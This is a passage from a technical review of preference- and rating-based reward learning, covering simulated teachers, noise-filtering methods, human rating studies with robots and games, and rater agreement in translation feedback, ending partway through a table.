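Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a standard set of simulated teachers for methods that learn from preferences. Each teacher compares two segments by their true returns:

- Oracle always prefers the segment with the higher return.
- Stoc follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close pairs.
- Mistake reverses one answer in ten, whatever the pair.
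- Equal declares a tie if the two returns differ by less than a threshold.
- Skip refuses to answer if both returns are below a threshold.
- Myopic gives more weight to the end of a segment. In a segment of 50 steps, the last ten carry about two thirds of the weight.

The threshold for Equal and Skip is a tenth of the current policy's average return over a segment of that length. It rises as the agent improves, so a difference in return that is large enough to produce a preference early in training may be treated as a tie later.

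The researchers trained PEBBLE and one older method with each teacher, ten times per task. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. Wrong answers from Stoc and Mistake often led to poor policies. On the harder tasks, such as walking on four legs, agents trained by Equal or Skip did better than those trained by Oracle, whose answers are all correct.

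Skip drops a pair when even the better segment has a low return, however similar or different the two segments are. Lee and colleagues describe it in their results as leaving out pairs with similar behaviour, but it keeps two excellent segments that look almost the same and drops two failures even if one is clearly worse. Skip's success therefore does not show that discarding near-equal pairs helps.

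Equal's success is more relevant to ties. It may come from the extra information in a declared tie, which shows that a difference is small, but the paper does not test this.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a later study, makes the advantage look less certain. It ran three learning methods with the same teachers, five times each. The table shows the average return for walking on four legs and the success rate for hammering.

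| | Oracle | Equal | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four legs, PEBBLE | 620 | 743 | 776 |
| Four legs, MRN | 683 | 667 | 653 |
| Four legs, RIME | 678 | 784 | 756 |
| Hammering, PEBBLE | 37% | 53% | 55% |
| Hammering, MRN | 67% | 44% | 52% |
| Hammering, RIME | 56% | 54% | 55% |

PEBBLE again did better with ties than with perfect labels, but MRN did worse on both tasks. The results also varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of 23 to 45 percentage points on hammering, so five runs are too few to tell which teacher is best. It is safer to conclude that declared ties do little harm compared with perfect labels.

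Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing pairs. On the four-legged task, asking about the pairs on which the reward model was least certain worked best. With the Equal teacher, this method led to more ties than random selection but still produced better walkers.

This looks like the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found when they chose uncertain pairs. The difference comes at least partly from the teachers. The Equal teacher calls a close pair a tie, while a teacher with noisy scores often picks the wrong winner. Close pairs seem to help when the teacher can call them ties but hurt when it picks a winner more or less at random. However, the two studies also used different tasks and kinds of feedback, and nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the teacher's answers.

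### Filtering out wrong answers

Cheng and colleagues tried to remove wrong answers from the training data. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so an answer that differs strongly from the reward model's prediction early in training is probably wrong.

Their filter rests on a short calculation. Suppose the loss on every correct answer is at most ρ. The model then gives the true winner a probability of at least exp(−ρ), so it gives the loser at most 1 − exp(−ρ). If the teacher named the loser by mistake, the loss on that answer is at least

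−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

If correct answers have a loss of at most ρ = 0.1, wrong ones have a loss of at least 2.35. The method keeps answers whose loss is below 2.35 plus a safety margin. This margin starts wide, because new kinds of behaviour can also cause a high loss, and narrows during training. The method reverses answers whose loss exceeds 6.9, which corresponds to a predicted probability of less than one in a thousand for the teacher's choice. It ignores answers with losses in between.

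The filter cannot catch errors on close pairs, which are the mistakes people make most often. If two segments are almost equally good, an accurate model gives each a probability near 50%, so the loss is about 0.69 whichever one the teacher chooses. The filter can still remove a careless click on an obvious pair.

Cheng and colleagues tested the new method with the Mistake teacher, which is equally likely to mislabel any pair, at five error rates up to 30%. Averaged over these rates, agents trained with PEBBLE pressed the button in 50% of attempts, and those trained with the new method did so in 86%. On the four-legged walker, the new method raised the return from 209 to 416, while on a simulated running robot the two methods performed equally well.

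At an error rate of 30%, they also compared the filter with simpler remedies:

| | Walking on two legs | Walking on four legs | Pressing a button | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| With label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Dropping answers with the highest loss | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Ordinary label smoothing barely helped, and Lee and colleagues had also found only marginal gains from it at an error rate of 10%. One reason is that the smoothing was too weak: a strength of 0.1 sets the winner's label to 0.95, but if 30% of answers are wrong it should be 0.7. A more basic limit is that a preference doesn't show how reliable it is, whereas scores give some indication, since a lead of three points is more trustworthy than a lead of half a point. This may be why adaptive smoothing helped Liu and colleagues while fixed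 smoothing did little in any of the studies.

More answers can make up for wrong ones. With 500 answers on the two-legged walker, the return under RIME fell from 909 at an error rate of 10% to 493 at 30%. Doubling the number of answers at the 30% error rate raised the return to 741. On the button task, doubling them at the same error rate raised the success rate from 39% to 80%.

### Avoiding pairs that are hard to judge

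Several later methods try to avoid close pairs. In *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues had the agent learn a variety of skills without reward and used them to produce segments that a teacher could easily tell apart. *SENIOR* (2025) points out that a reward model can be uncertain about a segment just because the robot hardly moves in it, and asking a person about such a segment is useless. It picks segments in which the robot moves a lot and pairs those whose movements go in different directions.

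In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a simulated teacher that skips a pair of segments when their returns are close, unlike the Skip teacher in *B-Pref*, which does not test for similarity. The *CLARIFY* teacher is also very undiscerning, since in the main experiments it skipped any pair whose returns differed by less than 50% or 70% of an average segment's return.

Their method represents each segment as a point in an abstract space. Training moves two points apart if the teacher could choose between the segments, and closer together if the teacher skipped the pair. The method then favours new pairs whose distance is typical of pairs the teacher could judge. The agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, so it can't produce clearer examples itself. The table shows the results at the 50% threshold. OPRL is an earlier method that picks the pairs on which several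 reward models disagree most.

| | Turning a dial | Hammering | Sweeping | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable pairs, plain reward model | 47% | 50% | 37% | 36% |
| Answerable pairs, OPRL | 32% | 13% | 26% | 16% |
| Answerable pairs, CLARIFY | 76% | 63% | 69% | 47% |
| Result, plain reward model | 14% | 0% | 23% | 323 |
| Result, OPRL | 57% | 15% | 61% | 646 |
| Result, CLARIFY | 78% | 27% | 68% | 796 |

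The results are success rates for the first three tasks and returns for walking. Choosing pairs by disagreement left the teacher unable to answer most questions, but it still produced much better policies than the plain reward model. The few answers the teacher did give must have been more useful, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that uncertain pairs are informative.

Asking only the easiest questions does not work either. When Mu and colleagues chose only the pairs most likely to be clear to the teacher, success fell from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on the sweeping task. They suspect that these pairs were too similar, so the teacher kept answering the same kind of question. Questions are more useful when the teacher can answer them and the reward model does not yet predict the answer reliably.

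A further experiment used human teachers, who gave 100 answers per training run on the walking task. With this method, they could answer 63% of the questions and agreed with the true return on 87% of those, compared with 53% and 67% for OPRL. The trained walkers reached an average return of 421 with this method and 266 with OPRL. Each method had only three runs, but the large gap in accuracy suggests that choosing clearer pairs reduces human errors as well as skipped questions.

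Kadokawa and colleagues train a new policy from scratch after every update of the reward model, because a policy that continues from the last one tends to behave much like it. They also reward the new policy for being easy to tell apart from earlier ones, giving this reward a weight of 60% and the learned preference 40%.

The simulated teacher's threshold for "can't decide" was 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, based on a test with five people. Every method needed more questions when the threshold was higher. At 0.4, a version without the reward for being distinct needed more than three times as many questions as the full method. Methods that compared attempts from a single policy did not learn the target posture within 2,000 questions.

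### How simulated errors differ from human ones

The simulated teacher in that study can't decide on any pair below the threshold and is always right above it. The five people became decisive gradually as the difference grew, and most of the choices they made were right even at the smallest differences. The simulation therefore leaves out useful answers that people would have given, but also leaves out their wrong ones. In the human test by Mu and colleagues, people could also answer a larger share of pairs, and answered more accurately, as the difference in return grew.

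All the simulated teachers described here also judge each item independently of earlier ones and by a fixed standard. Human scores lean towards the previous score, and human standards can drift. Adaptive smoothing would make the effect of drift worse, because it treats a large difference in scores as a sign of reliability. If a teacher becomes two points stricter during training, an early attempt gets two points more than an equally good late one, and the label favours the early attempt with a confidence of 0.97. Adding random noise to a simulation would not reveal this problem, however much noise is added.

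Simulations also cannot show what people base their judgements on. A simulated teacher's judgements are derived from the return, so its errors are always errors about the return. People may instead reject a successful attempt because it looks clumsy.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that simulated errors may not resemble human ones, and their test with people suggests that the difference can be large. Five students with no knowledge of robotics taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Each answered 100 questions from RIME and 100 from PEBBLE, in mixed order, without knowing which method had generated each question. Nearly 40% of the answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for backflips. That is more than the highest error rate in the simulations, yet the robot trained with RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed the one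 trained with PEBBLE.

If the students had reversed 40% of their answers at random, each answer would have carried at most 0.03 bits of information, and all 100 together about 3 bits. That seems too little to describe a backflip, even to a robot that has already explored many ways of moving. The students probably erred mostly on pairs where the choice mattered little, or else the experts' formula measured something different from what the students considered a good backflip.

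## Studies of people rating robots and games

Researchers often test methods for learning from human feedback only on simulated teachers. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review of preference-based methods from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the new algorithms were tested with people other than the researchers. The tests with people are mostly small, but they reveal behaviour that the simulations leave out. For example, people use the same scale in very different ways and often give different scores to attempts that earned the same return.

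### Ratings against preferences

In 2024, White and colleagues had 20 people teach simulated robots. Seven taught a robot to run, seven taught one to swim, and six taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Each person did two tasks for 30 minutes each, rating single clips and choosing between two clips. The tasks came in random order, with a break between them. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and the rating scale had only two classes.

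Participants gave 14.0 ratings a minute but 8.7 preferences. On the running task, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, which White and colleagues attribute mainly to the two clips often looking very similar. However, each preference requires watching two clips, so participants got through more clips per minute when comparing (17.4) than when rating (14.0). Ratings may therefore be quicker mostly because there is less to watch.

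In questionnaires, participants described comparing as more demanding and discouraging than rating, and they felt more successful when rating. They still liked the two methods equally. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

Robots trained on ratings ran and swam about as well as robots trained on preferences, or better, but the evidence that ratings have an advantage is weak. One participant's ratings produced a robot that ran very poorly, with a final reward below −10 when most others exceeded 20. With seven people per task, this result noticeably lowered the average. White and colleagues then compared only the three best participants and found a clearer lead for ratings, but choosing participants by their results makes the comparison unreliable. The backflip task has no suitable built-in reward, so the researchers watched videos of the best robots and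 judged the one trained on ratings closer to a proper backflip.

The robots learned even with two rating classes, which make at least half of all pairs tie. It probably helped that participants gave all their ratings in the first 30 minutes and training then continued without them. They therefore saw mostly early attempts, which even a crude scale can separate.

### How many classes to use

In a separate test, one of the researchers rated the running robot on scales with two to eight classes, with three training runs for each. Scales with three to seven classes did better than those with two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that too many classes make it hard to give each one a meaning and use it consistently. The result roughly agrees with the questionnaire studies, but it comes from a single rater who had helped design the method. It also suggests that the two-class scale in the user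 study put ratings at a disadvantage.

Even when a simulated teacher makes no mistakes, the best number of rating classes depends on the task and on the details of the fitting procedure. In White and colleagues' simulations, more classes helped a two-legged walker and hurt a four-legged one. Rose and colleagues, who used the same method in 2025, found the opposite for the four-legged robot: its average reward was 149 with two classes and 478 with six. For the running robot, the same increase in classes lowered the reward from 481 to 413. Other settings mattered as much as the number of classes. Changing only the activation function, a component of the reward network, raised the running robot's reward with two classes from 130 to almost 300.

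Wu and colleagues tested their combined loss on six simulated tasks, with 2,000 simulated ratings and two to six classes. Agents trained with it consistently outperformed those trained with the older method and, with a suitable number of classes, even outperformed an agent trained on the true reward. The suitable number varied between tasks, and a researcher working with people would not know it in advance.

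In *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) use the classes again after fitting the reward, to penalise the policy for behaving like the attempts in any class below the top one. The penalty is heaviest for the worst class. Their method outperformed White and colleagues' original in simulations. It suits coarse ratings because it needs only a rough sorting of attempts, but ratings that are slightly too low could harm it. If a teacher puts an excellent attempt one class below the top, the penalty pushes the policy away from excellent behaviour.

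### R4 with simulated ratings

R4, the method that ranks one trajectory from each class, outperformed White and colleagues' method in most simulated tests. In the first three tests, the reward model learned from a fixed set of rated trajectories, with five runs per method. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, the final return was −19.9 with R4 and −39.1 with the older method. R4 also learned faster at balancing a double pendulum and at running, but with so few runs the differences in final return on those two tasks were not statistically significant.

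In six more tasks, the simulated teacher rated new segments while the agent trained. The table gives the average final returns. The last column is for whichever of three preference-based methods did best on each task.

| | R4 | White and colleagues' method | Best preference-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Standing on two legs | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Running on two legs | 748 | 111 | 502 |
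| Walking on four legs | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Running on four legs | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Standing, humanoid robot | 537 | 5 | 30 |

Each method received the same number of judgements, but a rating could carry up to 4.1 bits of information, compared with at most 1 bit for a preference. Ratings could be this informative because the simulated teacher placed segments without error on scales of up to 17 levels, which few people could do.

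The older method may also perform better than it does in the table. Rose and colleagues used it to train a two-legged walker with 1,000 simulated ratings and a different learning algorithm, and reached average rewards of 839 to 931 with every setting of k they tried.

A learned reward that ranked trajectories more accurately did not always produce a better agent. On the running task, R4's learned reward agreed less with the true ranking than PEBBLE's did (0.60 against 0.88 on a scale from −1 to 1), but the agent trained with R4 ran much better, with a return of 748 against 464. One possible reason is that the researchers measured agreement on the trajectories from training, where mistakes about poor attempts count as much as mistakes about good ones.

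When the researchers varied the number of rating classes on Reacher, R4's results stayed about the same, while the older method's changed considerably. This matters when people give the ratings, because they choose very different scales if allowed to set their own.

### Eight people and two robots

The human study of R4 had eight participants. Seven rated clips of the Reacher arm and six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. The participants were not typical users, since seven of the eight had expertise in computing or AI, including three in reinforcement learning.

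Participants rated 159 clips of Reacher and 115 of Hopper, and the researchers drew 100 ratings at random from each set to train the reward models. The Reacher clips showed complete attempts of 50 steps. The Hopper clips lasted up to 200 steps because shorter ones had proved too hard to judge. Participants could replay or skip a clip. They also chose how many classes to use, and could add a new lowest class for a clip worse than any before it.

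Participants used between 4 and 12 classes. In the published data, they averaged 6.2 for Reacher and 6.6 for Hopper, close to the 6.5 categories in Miller's review. The match may be a coincidence, since Miller counted the categories people could identify correctly, while these participants chose how many to use.

The clips were spread very unevenly across the classes, and some classes held only one. A clip that is alone in its class appears in every draw R4 makes, so its rating influences the reward as much as all the ratings in a full class combined. If a participant gives one clip an 11 by mistake and never uses 11 again, R4 keeps training the reward to rank that clip above all the others.

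Despite this, R4 learned more from the human ratings than the older method did. For each participant and task, the researchers trained five reward models and then an agent on each. On Reacher, the average final return was −27.7 with R4 and −44.6 with the older method. On Hopper, it was 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the older method.

The researchers also report only a small gap between results with human and simulated ratings. In Reacher, for example, R4 reached −27.7 with human ratings and −19.9 in the earlier experiment with simulated ones. However, the clips that people rated had an average return of −13.3, because they came from an agent that had learned from the true reward. By this measure, the arms trained on either kind of rating did worse than the average clip, so the small gap between them is only weak evidence that human errors do little harm.

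Participants who were asked about their workload reported that rating took little effort. They filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Overall workload averaged 2.05, with 2.29 for mental demand and 1.29 for feeling insecure. Participants rated their own success at 4.86. The researchers introduced the questionnaire partway through, so the first three participants never filled it in, and nobody made comparisons instead of giving ratings. White and colleagues' study is therefore the better evidence that ratings are less tiring than preferences.

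### Different ratings for similar returns

Participants in the R4 study often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, whereas Liu and colleagues observed that people give similar attempts the same vague score. Both observations may be right, because attempts with similar returns need not look similar, and a careful person might have several reasons to rate them differently.

The return can be a poor measure of quality. Reacher's built-in reward depends mainly on the distance between the arm's tip and the target at each step, and the target is in a new place each episode. An arm that moves well towards a distant target can therefore get the same return as one that moves badly near a close target. Hopper's built-in reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, so a robot that stands still can get as high a return as one that hops several times and falls.

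The instructions also included qualities that the return does not fully capture. Participants were told that slow, controlled movements are better than fast, unstable ones, that an arm that stays near the target is better than one that touches it repeatedly, and, for Hopper, that a single hop is better than a brief attempt to stand. Anyone who follows these instructions will sometimes disagree with the return. The researchers favour this kind of explanation and see these disagreements as a sign of preferences that the built-in reward leaves out.

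Noise would produce the same pattern. The boundaries between rating classes add to it, because even a perfectly consistent person gives different ratings to two nearly equal clips that fall on either side of a boundary.

Having people rate the same clips again later would help to separate these explanations. Suppose one person's ratings of clips with equal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5, or a variance of 2.25. If the differences between that person's first and second ratings of each clip have a standard deviation of 1, the noise in a single rating has a variance of 1²/2 = 0.5. Noise then accounts for 22% of the variance, and the rest reflects stable opinions about the clips. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2, noise accounts for 89%. Second ratings that were generally lower than the first would indicate drift.

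The R4 study does not report having anyone rate the same clip twice, although 20 repeat ratings per person would have added only a few minutes to a session of about an hour. Comparing participants could partly substitute for repeat ratings, since they rated a fixed set of clips. If most of them rated a clip higher than its return would suggest, they probably saw a quality that the return omits. If their ratings deviated in different directions, the cause could be noise or personal taste.

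*From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a repeat test. One group of online workers scored a robot task on a scale, and another rated it good or bad. The researchers checked how consistently each person labelled the same data, and found the scores less consistent than the good-or-bad labels. Some of this inconsistency is unavoidable, because a scale with more levels gives people more ways to miss their earlier answer by one level. The researchers still conclude that scores help learning when the training method handles them properly.

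### The question and the rater

People also disagree because they understand the question differently. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024), one group of 18 people watched recordings of a robot arm making tea and repeatedly scored the robot from 0 to 100. Another 18 watched the same recordings and estimated what percentage of the task was complete. The table shows the average answers at the last step and, in brackets, the width of the range that contained the middle half of the answers.

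| What the robot did | Score | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Made the tea without mistakes | 95 (1) | 92 (3) |
| Dropped the cup onto the table, then finished | 63 (44) | 89 (15) |
| Missed the stirrer and stirred without it | 23 (50) | 61 (21) |
| Missed the stirrer, then went back for it | 82 (24) | 94 (8) |
| Dropped the cup at the start and failed | 91 (10) | 23 (18) |

When nothing went wrong, people agreed almost perfectly on both questions. Their scores diverged after a mistake that did not ruin the tea, probably because some people marked down the mistake and others judged the outcome. In the last recording, the final score was 91 even though the robot had failed. People were evidently scoring its latest movements, which looked fine, rather than the whole attempt.

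Asking about progress reduced the disagreement on all four flawed recordings, though on two of them the reduction was not quite statistically significant. This suggests that much of the spread in 0-to-100 scores comes from the vagueness of the question. In a separate test with two groups of 20 people, the two questions took about the same time and caused the same workload. One drawback of using progress as a reward is that a robot that drops the cup scores almost the same as one that puts it down gently.

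Some people rate far more generously than others, even when asked the same question. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 people rated how human-like 52 letters handwritten by a robot looked, on a scale converted to 0 to 100. One person's ratings averaged 50 and another's averaged 96, while the averages for the letters ranged only from 57 to 84. A reward model trained on a few ratings from each person, without data on who gave them, could easily overrate a letter because generous people rated it. Converting each person's scores into preferences before training removes this problem, but it can't restore the detail lost when someone gives almost everything close to the top score.

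The order in which people see robots may also affect their ratings. Participants in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) rated the first robot they saw 3.86 on average and the second 3.35. This is only weak evidence of an order effect, because the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either set of ratings and the robot's gripper stopped working properly partway through the study.

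### Moment-by-moment scores in games

Another kind of rating is a score that people adjust continuously while watching an agent live. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reanalysed such scores from 50 people. Each person had guided an agent in three computer games, spending five minutes on bowling and ten minutes each on a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. Each score was between −1 and 1 and applied to a sequence of three images and the agent's actions.

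To check whether ratings were consistent, Ji and Chen picked eight moments from each game and used an image-recognition network to find the closest match to each at least 100 steps away. The matched scenes were nearly identical, but the person rating them had often given them very different scores. Ji and Chen attribute this to people first rewarding an agent for exploring at all and later expecting it to head for the goal.

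The examples show inconsistency more clearly than drift. All the matched pairs come from one person, and Ji and Chen do not report whether the later score was usually lower. A person can also have good reason to score similar images differently. An agent that enters an empty room for the first time is exploring, but by the third time it is wasting time, so a lower score would be reasonable. Live scoring also leaves no time to think or rewatch a scene, so these scores are probably less consistent than ratings of whole clips.

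One remedy for drift in a person's rating standard is to compare only scores that the person gave at about the same time. A window of ten consecutive scores, which spans five seconds, yields 45 pairs. If the person's standard rises steadily by 0.5 over ten minutes, it moves by only about 0.004 within a window, so drift has almost no effect on the comparisons.

If the two scores in a pair differ by less than 5% of the total range, Ji and Chen treat the pair as a tie and set μ to one half. On the full scale from −1 to 1, this threshold is 0.1, so scores of 0.30 and 0.38 tie, while 0.30 and 0.45 count as a definite preference. They then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the pairs to learn a reward.

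This approach loses some information because no pair directly compares the beginning of a session with its end. The reward model has to infer how early and late moments compare from the features they share. Raters also tend to shift each score towards the previous one, which makes neighbouring scores too similar and may turn some real differences into ties.

Ji and Chen tested the rewards learned from preferences by letting the agents continue training without people, for 15 minutes in the bowling game and 50 minutes in the other two. They compared these rewards with a reward model that predicted the raw scores directly. They first used only the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, whose guidance earlier work had found to be better. With these people's scores, the preferences led to better agents in all three games. Dropping the short windows made the agents worse, and so did dropping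 the ties and treating every small difference in score as a preference. The result on ties is useful because the scores came from people.

With all 50 people included, however, the new method did slightly worse than the old one in the treasure hunt. Local comparisons remove the effect of slow changes in a person's standard, but they can't correct scores from inattentive or confused people.

A second version of the method therefore combines ratings from different people. It fits a separate reward model to each person's scores, compares every pair using all 50 models, and uses their average vote as the label. This version did best in all three games, whether it used all 50 people or only the top 15. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, it also beat a reward designed by experts.

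The combined version had up to 50 times as much human feedback, so some improvement was to be expected. But a single model trained on all the scores did worse than the combined version in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, though it did better at bowling. Averaging the votes also worked better than taking a majority, which ignores how strongly the models agree.

### Sliders for comparing robots

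A slider lets people say how much better one trajectory is than another without scoring either one alone. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues tested such a slider in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), using a robot that serves drinks. People watched two videos and moved the slider towards the one they preferred, in steps of 0.1 between −1 and 1. In the alternative, they chose the first video, the second or "About Equal".

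Their model assumes that the position of the slider is proportional to the difference in reward:

slider = (R(first) − R(second)) / (αδ)

Here δ is the largest difference between any two trajectories. The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how readily a person moves the slider to the end. With α = 0.5, any difference above δ/2 puts the slider at the end, so large differences look alike. The model then adds random noise and rounds the result to the nearest step.

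In simulations with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the slider recovered the true reward better than the three-way choice. Based on pilot trials with people, the researchers used 0.35 in the human studies, which is three and a half steps of the slider. With that much noise, someone whose correct answer is 0.2 puts the slider on the wrong side of the middle about 24% of the time. Under the model, the same person making the three-way choice picks the wrong option only 2% of the time, because they answer "About Equal" 78% of the time. The slider can still be more informative on average, because the fitting procedure allows for the noise.

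Wilde and colleagues ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people. Each person answered ten questions per method about the drink, the robot's speed and three other features of its path. In both studies, the reward learned from the slider better predicted people's answers to ten new questions. But the main test used only slider questions, which may have favoured the slider, because slider answers also reveal how far each person tends to move it.

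People then watched the trajectory that each learned reward ranked highest and rated how well it matched what they wanted. The slider had no significant advantage. It did slightly worse than the three-way choice when the questions were random and slightly better when the program chose informative ones. The slider may have had little room to improve on the three-way choice, which in the simulations already led to trajectories with 97% of the best possible reward. People found the three-way choice easier to use and did not find the slider more expressive.

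## Studies of people rating translations

The human studies with robots and games rarely had anyone judge the same item twice, so they could not separate noise from stable opinions. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had raters judge the same translations more than once. They also used the judgements to fit reward models and train a translation program, which gives some idea of how much the raters' imprecision harmed the final result.

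### Rating one translation or comparing two

Two programs translated German sentences from TED talks into English. The researchers picked 400 sentences whose two translations were similar in length but differed greatly in quality. They measured quality with chrF, an automatic score based on the short sequences of letters that a translation shares with a human translator's version.

Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen students compared the two translations of each sentence and could also answer "no preference". Both groups judged a quarter of the items a second time, mixed in with the rest.

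Students found comparing translations slightly easier than rating them. The average scores were 5.7 for comparing and 4.8 for rating, on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). Those who rated found it hard to weigh different kinds of error and to score long sentences with only a few serious mistakes. Those who compared had trouble with pairs that were similar or equally bad.

### Krippendorff's alpha

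Two people who give almost everything a 4 will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For numerical ratings, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same item. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data, whichever items they belong to. Alpha is 1 when people always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

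Suppose one teacher scores the five attempts at pressing a button 1, 4, 4, 7 and 9, and another scores them 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9. The observed disagreement is (1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.6, the expected disagreement is 14.4, and alpha is 0.96. Later in training, one teacher scores five good attempts 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and the other scores them 9, 8, 9, 8 and 9. The observed disagreement is still 0.6, because they again differ by one point on three attempts, but the expected disagreement drops to 0.56 and alpha to −0.08. A low alpha can therefore mean that the raters are careless or that the items are alike.

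### Agreement with others and with oneself

The table gives the alphas from the translation study.

| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, corrected for scale use | 0.28 | – |
| Same, without inconsistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Same, without disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| With oneself | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Raters agreed with each other about equally well on both tasks, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The alpha for ratings rises when raters agree that one sentence was translated well and another badly, even if they can't tell which of two translations of the same sentence is better. Agreement on comparisons depends only on that second judgment.

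Some of the disagreement over ratings came from how people used the scale. To correct for this, Kreutzer and colleagues subtracted each person's average from each of their ratings and divided the result by the standard deviation of that person's ratings. A rating of 4 becomes 0 for someone whose ratings average 4, but 1.5 for someone whose ratings average 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The correction raised alpha from 0.23 to 0.28, a statistically significant improvement. Comparisons need this correction less, because a person who rates generously is likely to favor both translations.

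The correction works well here because everyone rated the same translations. If one rater had seen only good translations, the correction would have made those translations look average. It also doesn't remove drift during the session, because it uses a single average for the whole session.

People agreed with themselves more than with others. Their agreement with themselves was somewhat higher when they compared translations (0.51) than when they rated them (0.40), but with so few participants, this difference was not statistically significant.

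The repeated items also show roughly how much of the disagreement is noise. For numerical ratings, alpha is close to the share of the variance that comes from the items. About 40% of the variance in one person's ratings was stable from one occasion to the next, and the other 60% was noise and drift. After the correction, 28% of the variance was shared with other raters, so about 12% reflected stable personal opinions. The same calculation for comparisons gives 49% noise, 24% shared judgement and 27% personal opinion.

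### Dropping raters and translations

Kreutzer and colleagues tried two filters. The first dropped people who often contradicted themselves on the repeated items, leaving eight of the 16 raters and five of the 14 people who compared translations. The second dropped the items that people disagreed about most, keeping at least 70% of all items.

Dropping disputed items raises agreement almost by definition, but agreement rose more for comparisons (from 0.24 to 0.35) than for ratings (from 0.28 to 0.32). A limited number of hard pairs must therefore account for a larger share of the disagreement over comparisons. In one of these pairs, the translations differ only in that one has "the people something" and the other has "people anything". The published average and standard deviation imply that answers split eight to six and that nobody chose "no preference". People may thus pick a winner even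 when the difference hardly matters and they could declare a tie. Such a pair causes no disagreement on a five-point scale if everyone gives both translations a 4.

The researchers had selected pairs with large differences in chrF, so they probably had few pairs this close. A program near the end of training produces many such pairs, and people would presumably agree even less about those.

A later overview, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020), cites the alphas of 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence that people rate translations more reliably than they compare them. But those figures describe only the most consistent half of the raters and the most consistent third of the people who compared translations. With everyone included, there was no such difference.

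Fewer, more consistent raters do not necessarily give a better average either. The reliability of an average of k judgements is about

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

This gives 0.86 for all 16 raters and 0.89 for the best eight, so dropping half of them helped little. For comparisons, it gives 0.81 for all 14 people and 0.76 for the best five, so dropping the other nine made the average worse.

### From judgements to a better translator

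The researchers then fitted two reward models, one to predict each translation's average rating after the correction for scale use, and the other to learn from the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. Because 800 translations are very few for a neural network, about four fifths of the training batches came from 90,000 other translations with automatic scores.

The researchers tested the reward models on 1,314 new translations, counting the edits needed to turn each one into a human translator's version. The table gives the size of the rank correlation between the rewards and these counts. It also gives the BLEU score that the general translation program reached on TED talks after reinforcement learning with each reward model. The program scored 27.0 without this training.

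| Source of the judgements | Correlation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.22 | 28.1 |
| Human ratings, consistent raters only | 0.23 | 28.1 |
| Automatic ratings | 0.26 | 28.2 |
| Human comparisons | 0.13 | 27.8 |
| Automatic comparisons | 0.13 | 27.8 |

Human ratings improved the program by 1.1 points and human comparisons by 0.8. Judgements computed automatically from a human translator's version did hardly any better, so the raters' imprecision made almost no difference at this stage. Averaging over 16 people had already removed much of it. The small number of judged translations limited the program far more. It reached 32.5 when every new translation it produced was scored automatically.

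Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that more reliable feedback leads to better reward models. Their results support this only weakly, because ratings and comparisons were about equally reliable before filtering, and dropping inconsistent raters barely changed the reward models. Ratings may have worked better simply because they provided 800 training examples, while comparisons provided 400. The researchers also didn't train a reward model on the 90,000 automatic scores alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain, if any, came from human feedback.

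### Star ratings from shoppers

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used ratings from eBay customers, who could give one to five stars to product titles translated from English into Spanish. Nobody told the customers what the stars meant, so unlike the students, they may not have been trying to judge the translations. They gave about 148,000 ratings to 69,412 titles, and half of the titles got five stars.

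The researchers trained a translation program on these ratings both directly and with an added reward model. They also ran both methods on a similar number of titles with automatic scores. As a check, they shuffled the ratings among the titles, which destroys any information in them. The table shows BLEU scores.

| | Shoppers' ratings | Automatic scores |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.4 | 28.4 |
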